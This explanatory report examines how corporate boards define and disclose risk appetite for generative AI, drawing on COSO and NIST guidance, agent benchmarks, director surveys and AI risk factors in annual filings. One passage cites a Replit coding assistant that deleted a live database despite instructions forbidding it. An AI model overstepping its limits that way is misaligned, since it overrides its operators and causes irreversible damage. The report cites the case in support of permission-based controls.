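# How corporate boards set and disclose risk appetite for generative AI

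## What a board's risk appetite is, and why generative AI is hard to fit into it

A board's risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk it is willing for the company to take in pursuit of the company's aims. A drug maker's board, for example, might accept a high risk of failure in research but almost no risk of contamination in its factories. Boards have long set risk appetite for credit, safety, legal compliance and cyber attacks, and they now have to do so for generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, code or actions in response to instructions. Companies use it to answer customers, summarise contracts and post accounting entries. Its outputs are sometimes false, inconsistent or unintended (model unreliability), and a falsehood stated with confidence is called a hallucination. Investors bear the losses when such errors are expensive, and they usually know only what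 the company chooses or is legally required to disclose.

### The board and its committees

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and large transactions, and oversees how executives handle risk. Management, the chief executive and the executives below, runs the business. Most directors of a large listed company are outsiders who meet several times a year, so they will never read a chatbot's logs or approve an individual software release. They depend on what management tells them. A statement of risk appetite is one of the few tools they have for guiding decisions made without them.

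Boards delegate much of this work to committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, and often risk as well. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies' audit committees to discuss policies on risk assessment and risk management. Banks and insurers tend to have a separate risk committee, and some companies have a technology committee.

A committee with "AI" in its name may be none of these. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private US body funded by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. Many companies follow its guidance on risk and internal control. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) suggests a "responsible AI committee" of employees from the legal, compliance, IT and risk departments, which would receive regular figures on AI use and pass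 the relevant ones on to the board. COSO wants those who oversee this committee to be able to challenge assumptions, ask for independent validation and order corrections.

### From appetite to limit

COSO defines risk appetite as the "types and amount of risk, on a broad level" that an organization will accept in pursuit of value. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, uses the same wording in its glossary entry *Risk Appetite*. Risk tolerance is a narrower term, which COSO defines as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective, and management sets it to match the appetite. COSO notes that companies typically express tolerance in financial reporting in terms of materiality, roughly the size of misstatement that would matter to a reasonable investor. In operations and compliance, they often express it as a permitted deviation in performance.

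NIST uses "risk tolerance" more loosely than COSO does. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, defines it as an organization's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", which is closer to what COSO calls appetite. For COSO, a tolerance is the measurable deviation a company will accept on one risk, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers. A company that reports having an AI risk tolerance may therefore mean a measurable limit or little more than an attitude. COSO's sense is more useful for finding out whether a statement ever became a limit. NIST provides no such figure because, it says, acceptable risk depends on the application. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where companies cannot yet specify their tolerances. NIST is now revising the whole framework, according to the opening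 page of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

A board's risk appetite is applied to an AI system in several steps, as in the example of an online retailer whose generative assistant answers customers and issues refunds. The board first adopts an appetite statement, which says that the company will use AI to speed up service but has very little appetite for misleading customers about money. Management turns this into a tolerance, a ceiling on the share of conversations in which the assistant misstates the refund policy. Managers then regularly report a key risk indicator, a number that shows whether a risk is nearing its tolerance. The retailer uses the share of wrong answers that reviewers find in each week's sample. It also sets a deployment limit, a rule that stops, narrows or conditions the use of an AI system. Once the indicator passes the ceiling,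 the assistant can no longer issue refunds and staff take over. The head of customer service then escalates the breach to the chief risk officer, who takes it to the board's risk committee with a plan to fix the problem.

COSO illustrates the middle of this chain with a company's forecasting model. The company sets a tolerance for how far forecasts may stray from actual results, and if the model falls outside it for two consecutive periods, the company retrains the model or returns to the earlier version. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes most of the same steps. Companies document their tolerances, check that the remaining risk stays within them, decide whether deployment should proceed, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that departs from its intended use. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. Engineers have nothing to test against if an appetite statement comes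 without a tolerance, and a system can keep running for months while an indicator shows red if no deployment limit is set.

The guidance is less settled on who should do what. COSO's earlier work on risk appetite has management develop, communicate and monitor it, "with board review and concurrence". GARP, an association of risk managers, describes thresholds that the ultimate owner of the risk, typically the board or the chief executive, approves in advance. NIST leaves the overarching policies on risk tolerance to an organization's governing authorities, gives executive leadership responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and has management align the technical work. A board can therefore say that it sets the company's risk appetite whether it chooses the limit itself or approves a document with little scrutiny, though it does much more in the first case. The 2026 paper does not settle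 the matter authoritatively either because, as KPMG (2026) points out, COSO's formal frameworks establish control expectations, while papers like this one only support their application.

### Why generative models strain the chain

Older office automation followed fixed rules, so it gave the same result each time it processed the same invoice, and a failed test pointed to a fault that someone could find and repair. A generative model produces its output by probability, so its answer to the same request can vary. COSO therefore tells companies to treat outputs as claims that need validation. A limit on such a system has to allow for some rate of error, so someone must decide what counts as an error, how many outputs to check and how often. COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on several tolerances at once, for such things as task accuracy, data leakage and bias, instead of a single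 pass-or-fail test.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) measured such errors in simulated business work. The three Salesforce researchers assembled 555 tasks in nine business areas, including retail, travel and customer support, and ran sixteen AI systems on them. Each task started from a fresh set of invented records, with another model playing the customer. The researchers checked both the reply and the work behind it, including whether the system had taken the required actions in the required order and left protected records alone. A task counted as a success only if every check that applied to it passed. On a single run, the systems succeeded on between 64% and 84% of tasks.

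The errors depended heavily on the use. Mean success across the sixteen systems was 90% in onboarding and 56% in customer support, so a single company-wide tolerance would be too loose for one department and unattainable for another. Results also varied from run to run. The leading system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three runs but completed only 78.2% of the tasks all three times. In 650 runs, about 40 per system, the reply passed its check but the task as a whole failed. Banerjee and colleagues trace one example in detail, in which a system put through a $15.50 purchase twice. The reply was acceptable, and the error showed only in the customer's doubled loyalty balance. A risk indicator based on reading transcripts would have missed it. The records were synthetic and the systems worked within one fixed setup of tools and instructions, so these percentages are not the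 error rates of any particular company's assistant, but they show how much a board could miss if it saw only the average.

Some tasks were evidently much harder for Gemini than others, however. It completed 78% of the tasks three times running, but would have completed only about 63% if its failures had fallen at random across them. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of ten agents on scanned financial records, the agents were consistent on a task even when they were wrong. A company can therefore look for the tasks that go wrong and keep the system away from them, but running a request twice and comparing the answers is a weak safeguard.

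Even a well-measured error rate can go out of date without any decision by the company, because most companies rent their models and suppliers replace them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while preparing the model reliability test in *Humanity's First Exam*. Before they could evaluate the model, Google retired it and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave it out of their results. A customer who had approved the older model based on its test results would have had to test again. NIST adds that a supplier may measure risk differently from the company using its system, and may not disclose how. One remedy is to monitor the system and go back to an earlier version if it gets worse. In a case COSO describes, a legal team found through quarterly monitoring that a supplier's update had made text recognition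 worse, and restored the earlier version within 24 hours. This remedy depends on the supplier still offering the earlier version.

Risk indicators can miss some use of generative AI. The tools need little more than a browser, and employees adopt them without asking, a practice known as shadow AI. An indicator that covers only approved systems will look acceptable even while staff paste contracts into an untested tool. COSO recommends periodic scans and surveys to find such use, and an inventory that lists an owner for every system.

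Agents increase the risk further because they carry out a series of steps with other software, such as changing a record or making a payment, with little human involvement. A wrong answer may do no harm if someone reads it critically, but a wrong payment has already left the account. Because failures differ so much in severity, a tolerance has to cover severity as well as frequency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The paper cites an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Withholding permission to delete is a stronger limit than instructing a model not to. COSO's accounting example relies on this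 stronger kind of limit. The agent can post an entry only when its match score passes a validated threshold and no policy exception arises. Everything else goes to a person, and changing the threshold requires approval from several people.

### Appetite statements, risk factors and working limits

A company's AI risk appetite statement is normally a private paper that directors and senior executives see and shareholders do not. Shareholders can instead read the risk factors, passages in a securities filing that warn investors of things that could harm the company. US listed companies include them in the Form 10-K, the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company sets its deployment limits through access permissions, software settings and staff procedures, and may never describe them in public.

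A risk factor describes a possible harm, while an appetite statement sets out how much of that harm the company will accept and what it will do beyond that point. A retailer that lets its AI assistant issue refunds unsupervised could publish an identical warning about inaccurate outputs and reputational damage to that of a rival that requires an employee to approve each refund. Lawyers have reason to draft risk factors broadly, since investors may sue over a risk the company failed to mention, whereas an appetite statement is useful only if it rules something out. A longer AI risk factor could reflect greater caution, greater exposure or a more thorough law firm.

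An appetite statement does not prove that a limit exists. Even where there is a limit, such as a confidence threshold, an engineer may have set it without any director knowing. That threshold may protect customers well, but it does not show that the board's appetite governs anything.

The same five questions therefore apply to every company, law and code that connects boards with AI risk:

1. What was stated: a general attitude, a warning, or a tolerance that someone could measure?
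2. To whom: the board, a regulator, investors or the public?
3. What limit on the use of AI followed, if any?
4. Who set that limit: the board, a board committee, management, a supplier or a regulator?
5. What evidence shows that it held, such as a postponed launch, a system switched off or an outside audit?

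## What directors say about risk appetite and AI oversight

Companies rarely publish their risk appetite statements, so outsiders mostly learn about them by asking directors. The fullest recent study is *Remaking risk oversight*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Board Matters at EY, the accounting and consulting firm. For the study, Corporate Board Member, a publisher and events business for company directors, surveyed 157 directors of US public companies. EY helped write the questionnaire and analysed the anonymised answers. It also interviewed four current or recently retired risk executives, and audit or risk committee chairs from seven companies.

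The survey is about risk in general. AI appears in the published questions only as an example, alongside cyber attacks and geopolitics, of a risk for which a board might set up a new committee. The results show how often companies write down a risk appetite of any kind. The share with a written appetite for AI is very unlikely to be higher than that.

### How many companies write it down

When EY asked directors how clearly their company had articulated its risk appetite, 43% said the company had formally articulated and documented it, 29% said it had articulated but not documented it, and 25% said people broadly understood it but nobody had written it down. Excluding financial companies, the share reporting a documented appetite falls to 30%, because regulators require many financial firms to document theirs. Somewhat more than a quarter of the respondents came from financial companies,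 so roughly three quarters of the directors at those companies must have reported a documented appetite.

These are shares of directors, which may differ from shares of companies. EY gives no response rate, and even with a random sample of 157, the 43% could be off by about eight percentage points either way. More than half of the directors came from companies with revenue below $2 billion, so the very largest companies, which tend to have bigger risk departments, make up only a modest part of the result.

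Yet 58% of the directors said their board continuously reassesses the company's risk appetite as conditions change. At least 15% must therefore sit on boards that keep reassessing an appetite nobody has documented. EY questions how effective this can be without a baseline. Without a written record, a board may tolerate more errors this year than last without noticing the change.

Directors were more positive about thresholds. In the survey, 63% considered clear triggers or thresholds for reassessing strategy critical to effective risk discussions, and 72% thought management's reports on them were robust or had only non-material gaps. For the timely monitoring of key risk indicators, the latter figure was 84%. But boards use these thresholds to decide when to reconsider strategy, and EY published no results on deployment limits. Directors also cannot easily see what management leaves out of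 the reports they were rating.

### Documentation and confidence

Of the directors who were confident in their board's approach to risk oversight, 50% reported a formally documented risk appetite, compared with 23% of less confident directors. EY highlights this gap and encourages boards to document their risk appetite.

The gap is probably not just chance, but its size is very uncertain. Because 80% of respondents were fully or mostly confident, the less confident group had only about 31 people, of whom about seven (23%) had a documented appetite. If this were a random sample, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 44 percentage points. The same figures imply that most directors were confident with or without a documented appetite, roughly 90% of those with one and about 72% of those without.

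None of this shows that documentation improves oversight. EY measured how directors felt at a single moment and did not record losses avoided or projects stopped. Financial companies probably distort the comparison. They often have to document their appetite, and they also tend to have risk committees and chief risk officers, who could make directors confident even if the document doesn't. EY does not report a comparison that excludes these companies, which would be a simple check. A well-run board may also produce both good paperwork and confident directors, and a director who thinks well of the board might be more willing to call its appetite "formal".

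Directors' confidence is a doubtful measure of their oversight. In the same survey, 42% of directors said the failure of a critical vendor would disrupt their company significantly or severely, but only 27% regularly received reports on how much their company depends on key vendors. Such reports would be useful to the board of a company that rents its AI model from one supplier.

The link between confidence and thresholds is no stronger. EY reports that 79% of confident directors receive robust reporting on thresholds, compared with 43% of less confident directors. The average of these figures, weighted by group size, is 72%. That matches the share of directors who called the reports robust or found only non-material gaps, so EY apparently counts both answers as "robust". Better evidence would come from comparing companies' decisions before and after they wrote down a risk appetite.

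### What the AI surveys add

Five surveys from 2025 and 2026 did ask about AI. Consulting and accounting firms ran three of them. Protiviti produced *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) with BoardProspects, a recruitment marketplace for directors. KPMG's *2025 Survey* (2025) dealt specifically with generative AI, and Deloitte ran a poll that Marks, Abrash and Probst summarise in *Governance of AI*. The other two are the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, and *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2025) from Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member.

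| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protiviti | 772 directors and executives worldwide, late 2025 | How far does the board integrate AI into its agenda? | 26%: a regular topic at every meeting | Consulting on AI, risk and internal audit |
| Marks and colleagues | Directors and executives; no number given | How often is AI on the board agenda? | 17%: every meeting; 31%: not on the agenda | Deloitte: audit and consulting |
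| NACD | Over 200 US public company directors, 2025 | Does the full board set aside agenda time for AI? | 62%: yes | Membership, training and certification |
| Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member | US public company directors, August 2025; no number given | Has the board discussed or adopted policies on AI governance, ethics or risk oversight? | 22%: adopted formal policies | Diligent: governance and risk software |
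| KPMG | 93 US directors, early 2025 | How far has the company got with generative AI? | 9%: processes to measure bias or drift | Audit, tax and advisory work |

Every sponsor has something to sell to a board that feels it is behind. Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member report that only 22% of boards have formal policies, and a few pages later their report ends with an advertisement for Diligent's AI governance products. The number may still be right, but the sponsor's interest is a reason to look closely at who answered. The publishers describe "a focus-group style survey of a select group", so the percentage is a rough indication at best.

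NACD's finding that 62% of boards set aside agenda time for AI is compatible with the much lower shares that discuss it at every meeting, because a board that discusses AI once a year can truthfully say that it sets aside time. The difference between Deloitte's 17% and Protiviti's 26% does not establish a trend, because the two surveys had different respondents. More than a third of Protiviti's were executives who did not sit on the board. Protiviti also concedes that some respondents may have answered only for the full board and ignored its committees. This could matter a good deal, since 27% said their board spreads AI oversight across its standing committees and 13% said it works mainly through one.

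Protiviti emphasises that 63% of organisations reporting high returns from AI discuss it at every board meeting, against 13% of those reporting low returns, but boards may discuss AI more because it is already making money. Protiviti also claims in the report's summary that 95% of organisations confident about integrating AI are "seeing significant ROI" (return on investment), whereas the detailed results show the converse, that 95% of organisations with high returns were confident. Only 18% of all respondents reported high returns while 58% were confident, so at most about three in ten confident organisations could have had high returns.

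Policies are even harder to compare. In the Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member poll, 31% of directors said their board had discussed AI policies without adopting any, 29% said the subject was on an upcoming agenda, and 19% said there were no plans to discuss it. Nearly half of these boards, then, had not discussed a policy. KPMG found that 70% of directors said their company was developing a responsible-use policy for employees, and 43% said it had already published usage guidelines. Diligent asked what the board had adopted, whereas KPMG asked what the company was doing, and more than half of KPMG's respondents answered for private companies, non-profits or other bodies. An employee policy may well limit how AI is deployed, for example by banning staff from pasting client data into public chatbots, but management could have written it without the board, and a board policy on AI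 ethics might not set any limits.

### Which AI measures reach the board

A company that sets a tolerance for wrong answers needs someone to count them. KPMG asked directors to pick up to three generative AI risks that concerned them most, and 45% chose inaccurate results, including hallucinations. Only 9%, or about eight people, said their company had processes to measure bias or drift (a change in a model's performance over time), compared with 8% the year before. These answers suggest that directors worried about model unreliability well before their companies measured it, although the answers are almost two years old and a company might check accuracy in some other way.

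It is less clear what information the board itself receives. Protiviti lists measures that directors should consider asking for, including the frequency and severity of AI risk issues escalated to the board and the percentage of major AI projects that go through a formal risk review. None of the measures is a system's error rate, and Protiviti does not report how many boards receive them. NACD (2025) reported in a press release that few boards had built AI into their governance structures, strategy or risk monitoring, but it did not give a figure.

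In the autumn of 2025, more than 200 US public company directors answered *What Directors Think*, an annual survey by Corporate Board Member and Diligent. 27% said their board's crisis exercises included AI-related risks, compared with 63% for cyber attacks and data breaches. Only 8% said their board had strong AI expertise. Similarly, PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* reports that 71% of directors in the firm's 2026 survey named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening. PwC, which advises companies on AI, gives no sample size with the figure.

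None of the published results show how many boards have set a tolerance for AI errors, or how many have seen one breached. Marks and colleagues suggest that boards ask whether management has properly defined the company's risk appetite for AI, which leaves the definition to management, but they don't report how many companies have done so. The closest thing to a deployment limit is a pause in adoption, and 5% of directors told KPMG their company had paused generative AI until regulation became clearer. Those pauses came from legal uncertainty, not from a tolerance for wrong outputs. Directors' answers therefore provide very little support for the warnings about AI that large companies increasingly print in their annual reports.

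Some widely quoted figures measure directors' own use of chatbots rather than their oversight of the company's AI. In 2026, Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reported that 82% of 104 US public company directors had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. 54% said their company had no guidance for such use, and 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board. Such use risks leaking board papers and losing legal privilege. A board could ban chatbots from its own meetings and still set no limits on the company's customer assistant. *What Directors Think* mixes up the two subjects when it cites Diligent's 22% as the share of directors with processes to guide their own AI use. The question was about AI governance, ethics and risk oversight generally.

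### Power's criticism and the directors' reply

Even if every company documented its risk appetite, the documents might change very little. In *The risk management of nothing*, Michael Power (2009), an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, blamed an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite for part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He was criticising enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of a company's risks within one system, which COSO recommends. The company identifies its risks, decides how much it will accept and adds controls until the total falls below that level.

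*The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a review on the management blog Eight to Late, quotes Power's essay at length. Power first objects that a company does not have a single risk appetite. Its sales staff and auditors, for instance, see the same risk differently, and one company-wide figure conceals the disagreement. He also argues that the system encourages "rule-based compliance". Staff spend their days producing evidence and ticking boxes, which reassures them and leaves them little time or wish to imagine what else could go wrong. Finally, he argues that controls designed separately for each unit miss the risks that arise from connections between units. One reader of the review, who had been through such an exercise with a consultant, called it "almost a ritual".

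This criticism fits generative AI fairly well. Banerjee and colleagues' tests showed that error rates differ between departments as much as attitudes to risk do. If two departments rent the same model, a faulty update could affect both at once, and neither department's indicator would show the connection. A board could also declare a low appetite for inaccurate AI output and receive a reassuring report each quarter without learning that nobody checks a sample of the outputs.

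There is some evidence from inside companies that written risk appetites can fail in this way. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, examined how boards used their appetite statements for non-financial risks such as breaking the law. Its *How do directors and officers use risk appetite statements* describes companies that stayed outside their stated appetite for significant periods. Some metrics did not represent the company's actual risk, and reports to the board did not always match the metrics in the statement. The review is stronger evidence than a survey because ASIC compared what boards had written with what happened. It was not about AI, but chatbot errors are also non-financial risks, and they are newer and harder to measure than most.

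Several directors EY interviewed would accept part of this. They said the document matters less than the conversations needed to produce it, because those conversations give the board and management a shared understanding of which risks the company will take. One director said setting an appetite can feel "like an academic exercise" at first, but soon becomes a practical discussion of why the board is comfortable with a given level of risk and which decisions it would rule out. Power proposed a similar remedy, in which boards treat appetite as the outcome of a continuing process, "involving values as much as metrics", where people with different views of a risk argue it out. *Toolmaking in Risk Management* offers some support from two case studies, in which formalising risk appetite helped managers consider several values in their decisions.

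Board discussion can produce a real limit on risk. A risk executive told EY that one board involved the chief risk officer in strategy discussions, which delayed a product launch until the company was better able to handle the risks. But a launch is a single large decision that comes before the board, while the engineer who decides when a retailer's AI assistant must stop issuing refunds is not at the meeting and needs a specific number. Discussion therefore cannot replace a written risk appetite statement for generative AI, although the limits in that statement may be wrong if nobody debated them.

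A strict numerical limit can have side effects too. Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019) argue in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* that limits may prompt managers to take risks covertly or test how far the limits will stretch. Their argument is theoretical, and they still consider risk appetite a valuable tool. With AI, the most likely example is an employee who finds the approved assistant too restricted and turns to an unapproved one. A board that tightens a limit would therefore want to know whether unapproved use has risen.

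One EY interviewee did not want staff to refuse something just "because of our policy" and preferred to take the time to challenge the policy. This is sensible if the challenge comes before the limit changes, as in COSO's accounting example.

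## AI risk factors in the annual reports of large US companies

In 2023, 12% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US listed companies, reported AI as a material risk in their Form 10-K. By August 2025, the share had reached 72%. Both figures come from *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, by The Conference Board, a non-profit business think tank that worked on the count with the data firm ESGAUGE.

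Most of the increase came in a single year. The share for 2024 was 58%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Reputation, security, compliance* (2025). The starting point was low partly because the people drafting the 2023 filings had less than three months to think about ChatGPT. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, and most large companies file their annual reports in February.

### From 72% to 83%

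The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 83%. It was published in April 2026, but its data end in December 2025. Both this figure and the earlier 72% are for 2025, but the 72% covers only filings available by August 15. That cutoff excluded the 2025 reports of companies such as Disney and Visa, whose fiscal years end in late September.

Late filers may not fully explain the difference between 72% and 83%. On an index of 500 companies, the difference is about 55 companies, which late filers could plausibly account for if the 72% was a share of the whole index. But the Journal of Accountancy describes it as a share of the companies that had already reported. For late filers to explain the difference in that case, about two fifths of the index would have had to file after mid-August, and all of them would have had to mention AI. The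 Conference Board's April release does not explain the change, so it is weak evidence that disclosure was still rising.

The earlier rise is much more certain because other counts also show it. For 2024, Deloitte and USC Marshall's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* found that over 60% of the S&P 500 companies reviewed disclosed AI risks. Ma (2024), in *The number of Fortune 500 companies flagging AI risks has soared 473.5%*, reported that 281 (56%) of the 500 US companies with the highest revenue did so. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), which covers 80 of the top 100 companies by revenue, shows the share rising from 69% in 2024 to 89% in 2025.

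These counts all cover more than generative AI. As Vien (2025) notes in *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a 'material risk'*, the Conference Board's definition of AI also includes robotics, automation and older machine learning. A manufacturer that reports risks from warehouse robots is therefore counted the same way as a bank that reports risks from its chatbot.

### The count of all US filers

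The most transparent count covers far more companies and gives a much lower total. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), a study from Maastricht University, covers more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for the financial years 2020 to 2024. The researchers searched the text for a published list of terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and recorded which part of the filing each match appeared in. They found over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 different sentences. They read a random sample of 385 matches, and only two were unrelated to AI.

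The share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Nearly all of the growth came after 2022, when the share was still about 6%. Even in 2024, the risk section had an average of only 2.7 sentences about AI per company.

A keyword search counts passing mentions as well as warnings, so two of the researchers also labelled sentences from 50 companies by hand. Of the 495 sentences, they dropped 51 that were headings or did not describe a risk, and sorted the rest into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks. Societal risks included cyber attacks, bias and technical failure. Working separately, the two researchers agreed 90% of the time on whether a sentence described a legal risk, but their agreement on competitive risks was only moderate after allowing for chance.

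The 43% should be compared with the Conference Board's 72% rather than its 58%, since companies file their reports on 2024 in 2025. The counting methods cannot explain the gap, because a search that catches every mention of AI should, if anything, produce a higher total than a count of material risks. The two figures cover different groups of companies. The 50 companies in the hand-labelled sample include a private credit fund, a helium producer and several small drug developers, and US rules let smaller companies leave risk factors out of the 10-K. Warnings are more common among larger companies, rising from 43% of all filers to at least 72% of the S&P 500 and 89% of the very large companies that EY examined.

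Autonomy Institute's *Their capital at risk* (2025) instead looked for changes in the text, using language models to help compare each S&P 500 company's latest risk factors with its previous ones. The latest filings were those submitted by May 1, 2025, according to the institute's *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties*. The think tank found that 380 companies, about 76%, had added or expanded AI risks in a year. The Conference Board's August count found a smaller share reporting any AI risk at all, so the two organisations must disagree about what counts as an AI risk.

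### Which risks companies name

The Conference Board also sorted the 2025 warnings by type.

| Type of AI risk | S&P 500 companies | What they warn about (number of companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 38% | Projects that fail or disappoint (45); mistakes by AI that customers use (42); mishandled private data (24) |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | Stronger attacks (40); weaknesses at suppliers (18); data breaches (17) |
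| Law and regulation | About 12% | Changing rules (41); compliance and enforcement (12); unsettled questions of liability and copyright (6) |
| Intellectual property | 24 companies | Copyright disputes, stolen trade secrets, contested training data |
| Privacy | 13 companies | Exposure of sensitive data under US and European privacy law |
| Technology adoption | 8 companies | High costs and disappointing returns |

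Reputational risk ranks first here, but other counts rank the risks differently. In the Maastricht sample, companies devoted an average of 11 sentences to legal risks from AI and two to reputational ones. Autonomy found that, in a single year, 193 S&P 500 companies added or expanded text about malicious actors using AI. The Conference Board, by contrast, reports that 20% of companies cited cybersecurity risk from AI in both 2024 and 2025.

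Part of the reason is that almost any failure can lead to reputational damage. A warning that a chatbot's mistake could hurt the brand might count as a reputational risk in one study and a technical failure in another. The Conference Board also seems to have put most companies under only one or two headings, since the shares in the table add up to about 80%, or an average of 1.1 headings per company that reported an AI risk. By contrast, the Maastricht researchers found that many companies mention several types.

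Executives rank AI risks in yet another order, so the ranking in annual reports is a poor guide to what worries them. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, mostly at US public companies, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches as the AI risk most significant to their company. Privacy followed at 33%, operational and implementation risk at 28%, and legal liability at 27%.

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of companies disclosing an AI risk rose from 14 to 63 in financial services, from 5 to 47 in health care and from 8 to 48 among industrial companies. Forty-eight information technology companies also disclosed one in 2025. Rates are more informative than these totals because the sectors differ in size. Thomson Reuters' *Majority of large companies say they have material AI risks, report says* gives rates from the Deloitte and USC study of 2024 filings. AI appeared in the risk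 factors of 37 of 45 technology companies and 56 of 70 financial companies, but only 9 of 23 energy companies.

### How often companies mention wrong answers

Very few large companies warn specifically that AI may give false answers. The Journal of Accountancy lists "hallucinations and inaccurate outputs" among the Conference Board's smaller categories but gives no number. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) reports that only "a handful" of companies have addressed the risk that unreliable AI content could undermine trust or bring regulatory consequences. Pomerantz is a law firm that represents investors in lawsuits against companies, so it has an interest in finding disclosures inadequate. Counting the 42 companies that cite risks from AI used by customers would raise the total, since some of them mention errors and inappropriate responses, but all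 42 make up only about 8% of the index.

Of the 50 companies in the hand-labelled Maastricht sample, 27 mentioned AI in connection with cyber attacks and similar misuse. Only seven mentioned false or misleading information, and five of those were among the ten largest technology companies, some of which run social networks and may have had their users' posts in mind. Nineteen companies fell into a broader category, AI that lacks capability or robustness. Roughly a third of companies that discuss AI risk may therefore admit that the technology could perform badly, while far fewer mention falsehoods. These proportions are rough because the researchers chose the companies from three separate groups, and one company could appear in both categories.

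Judging by KPMG's survey, directors are more concerned about accuracy than these filings suggest. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of legal liability may discourage companies from acknowledging technical limitations. They also found that the largest technology companies tend to attribute problems to other people's faulty data or misuse, and rarely discuss their own part in building the systems. An investor who finds no mention of hallucination in a 10-K cannot conclude that the company's systems seldom hallucinate.

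### What the warnings tell an investor

Target, the US retailer, disclosed AI risks for the first time in March 2025. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* quotes the passage, which warns of harm to Target's reputation and competitive position if its use of generative AI "becomes controversial or is inaccurate or ineffective". An investor comparing this with the previous year's report would see that Target had added a risk that covers inaccurate output, but not whether the company had started using AI in a new way, how often its systems were wrong, or what would happen if they got worse.

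Citigroup's warning is more specific to its business. Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, quotes a passage from the bank's February 2025 10-K that describes an increased risk of fraud, including identity theft and the "bypassing of verification controls". The passage also lists stolen funds, unauthorised transactions and exposed client information. Criminals create this risk with AI, so Citigroup would face it even if it banned generative AI from its own offices. The passage is useful for assessing fraud losses but does not cover the reliability of the bank's own systems.

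Tempus AI, a health-care company whose products depend on AI, comes closest to naming model unreliability directly. Its report for 2025 lists accuracy first among the problems with AI output that could affect the business, ahead of bias, toxicity and copyright infringement. Visa's report for the same year is much vaguer. It describes the company's use of AI as "subject to various risks at each stage of use", which could apply to almost any company or technology.

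Neither these passages nor the wording that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote contains an error rate, a threshold or a use of AI that the company has ruled out. Meta offers "no assurance" that AI will improve its products. Cognizant, an IT services company, does mention a control when it warns that testing AI for accuracy, security and bias is expensive enough to affect its profit margins. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, admits that neither its sponsor nor the businesses it owns can fully validate the accuracy of AI output, but in the quoted text it does not state what those businesses may use the output for.

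A company could give investors a number without revealing trade secrets, such as the amount above which a person approves every refund, or how many AI systems it withdrew during the year because they exceeded its error limit. Lawyers would probably resist, since investors could sue if the company breached a published limit. But the broad warnings they prefer may not offer much protection, because courts tend to give companies little credit for boilerplate. The Pomerantz Monitor notes that 11 S&P 500 companies cited reputational risks from AI without explaining what might cause them.

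Some companies' AI risk factors are becoming more detailed. According to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*, Autonomy found that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year. In EY's group of very large companies, the share with a separate AI risk factor rose from 14% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. But EY says the new risk factors covered much the same topics as the previous year's.

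### Copying or real exposure

The rise may have occurred because lawyers followed other companies in listing AI as a risk, or because companies became more exposed to it. These explanations could both be true, but if the warnings are mostly copied, investors can learn little about a company from its new AI risk factor.

Lawyers' comments are good evidence that companies copy one another's risk factors. In *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025), who practise at the law firm Jones Walker, describe the drafting of risk factors as "inherently defensive and often influenced by peer bench-marking". They caution that the trends do not necessarily reveal which risks companies consider most significant. Goodwin's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025) quotes Kaitlin Betancourt, a partner at the firm, as saying that companies "risk being the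 outlier" if they leave AI out. Once most companies in an industry include a warning about AI, the safest course for the rest is to add one, whatever they do with the technology.

The speed of the rise also suggests that companies changed how they draft risk factors. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which 55% of organisations worldwide reported using AI in 2023 and 78% in 2024. Only 12% of S&P 500 companies warned about AI in their 2023 filings. Many must therefore have been using some form of it for years without treating it as a material risk. Their use of AI grew after 2023, but much more slowly than their warnings did.

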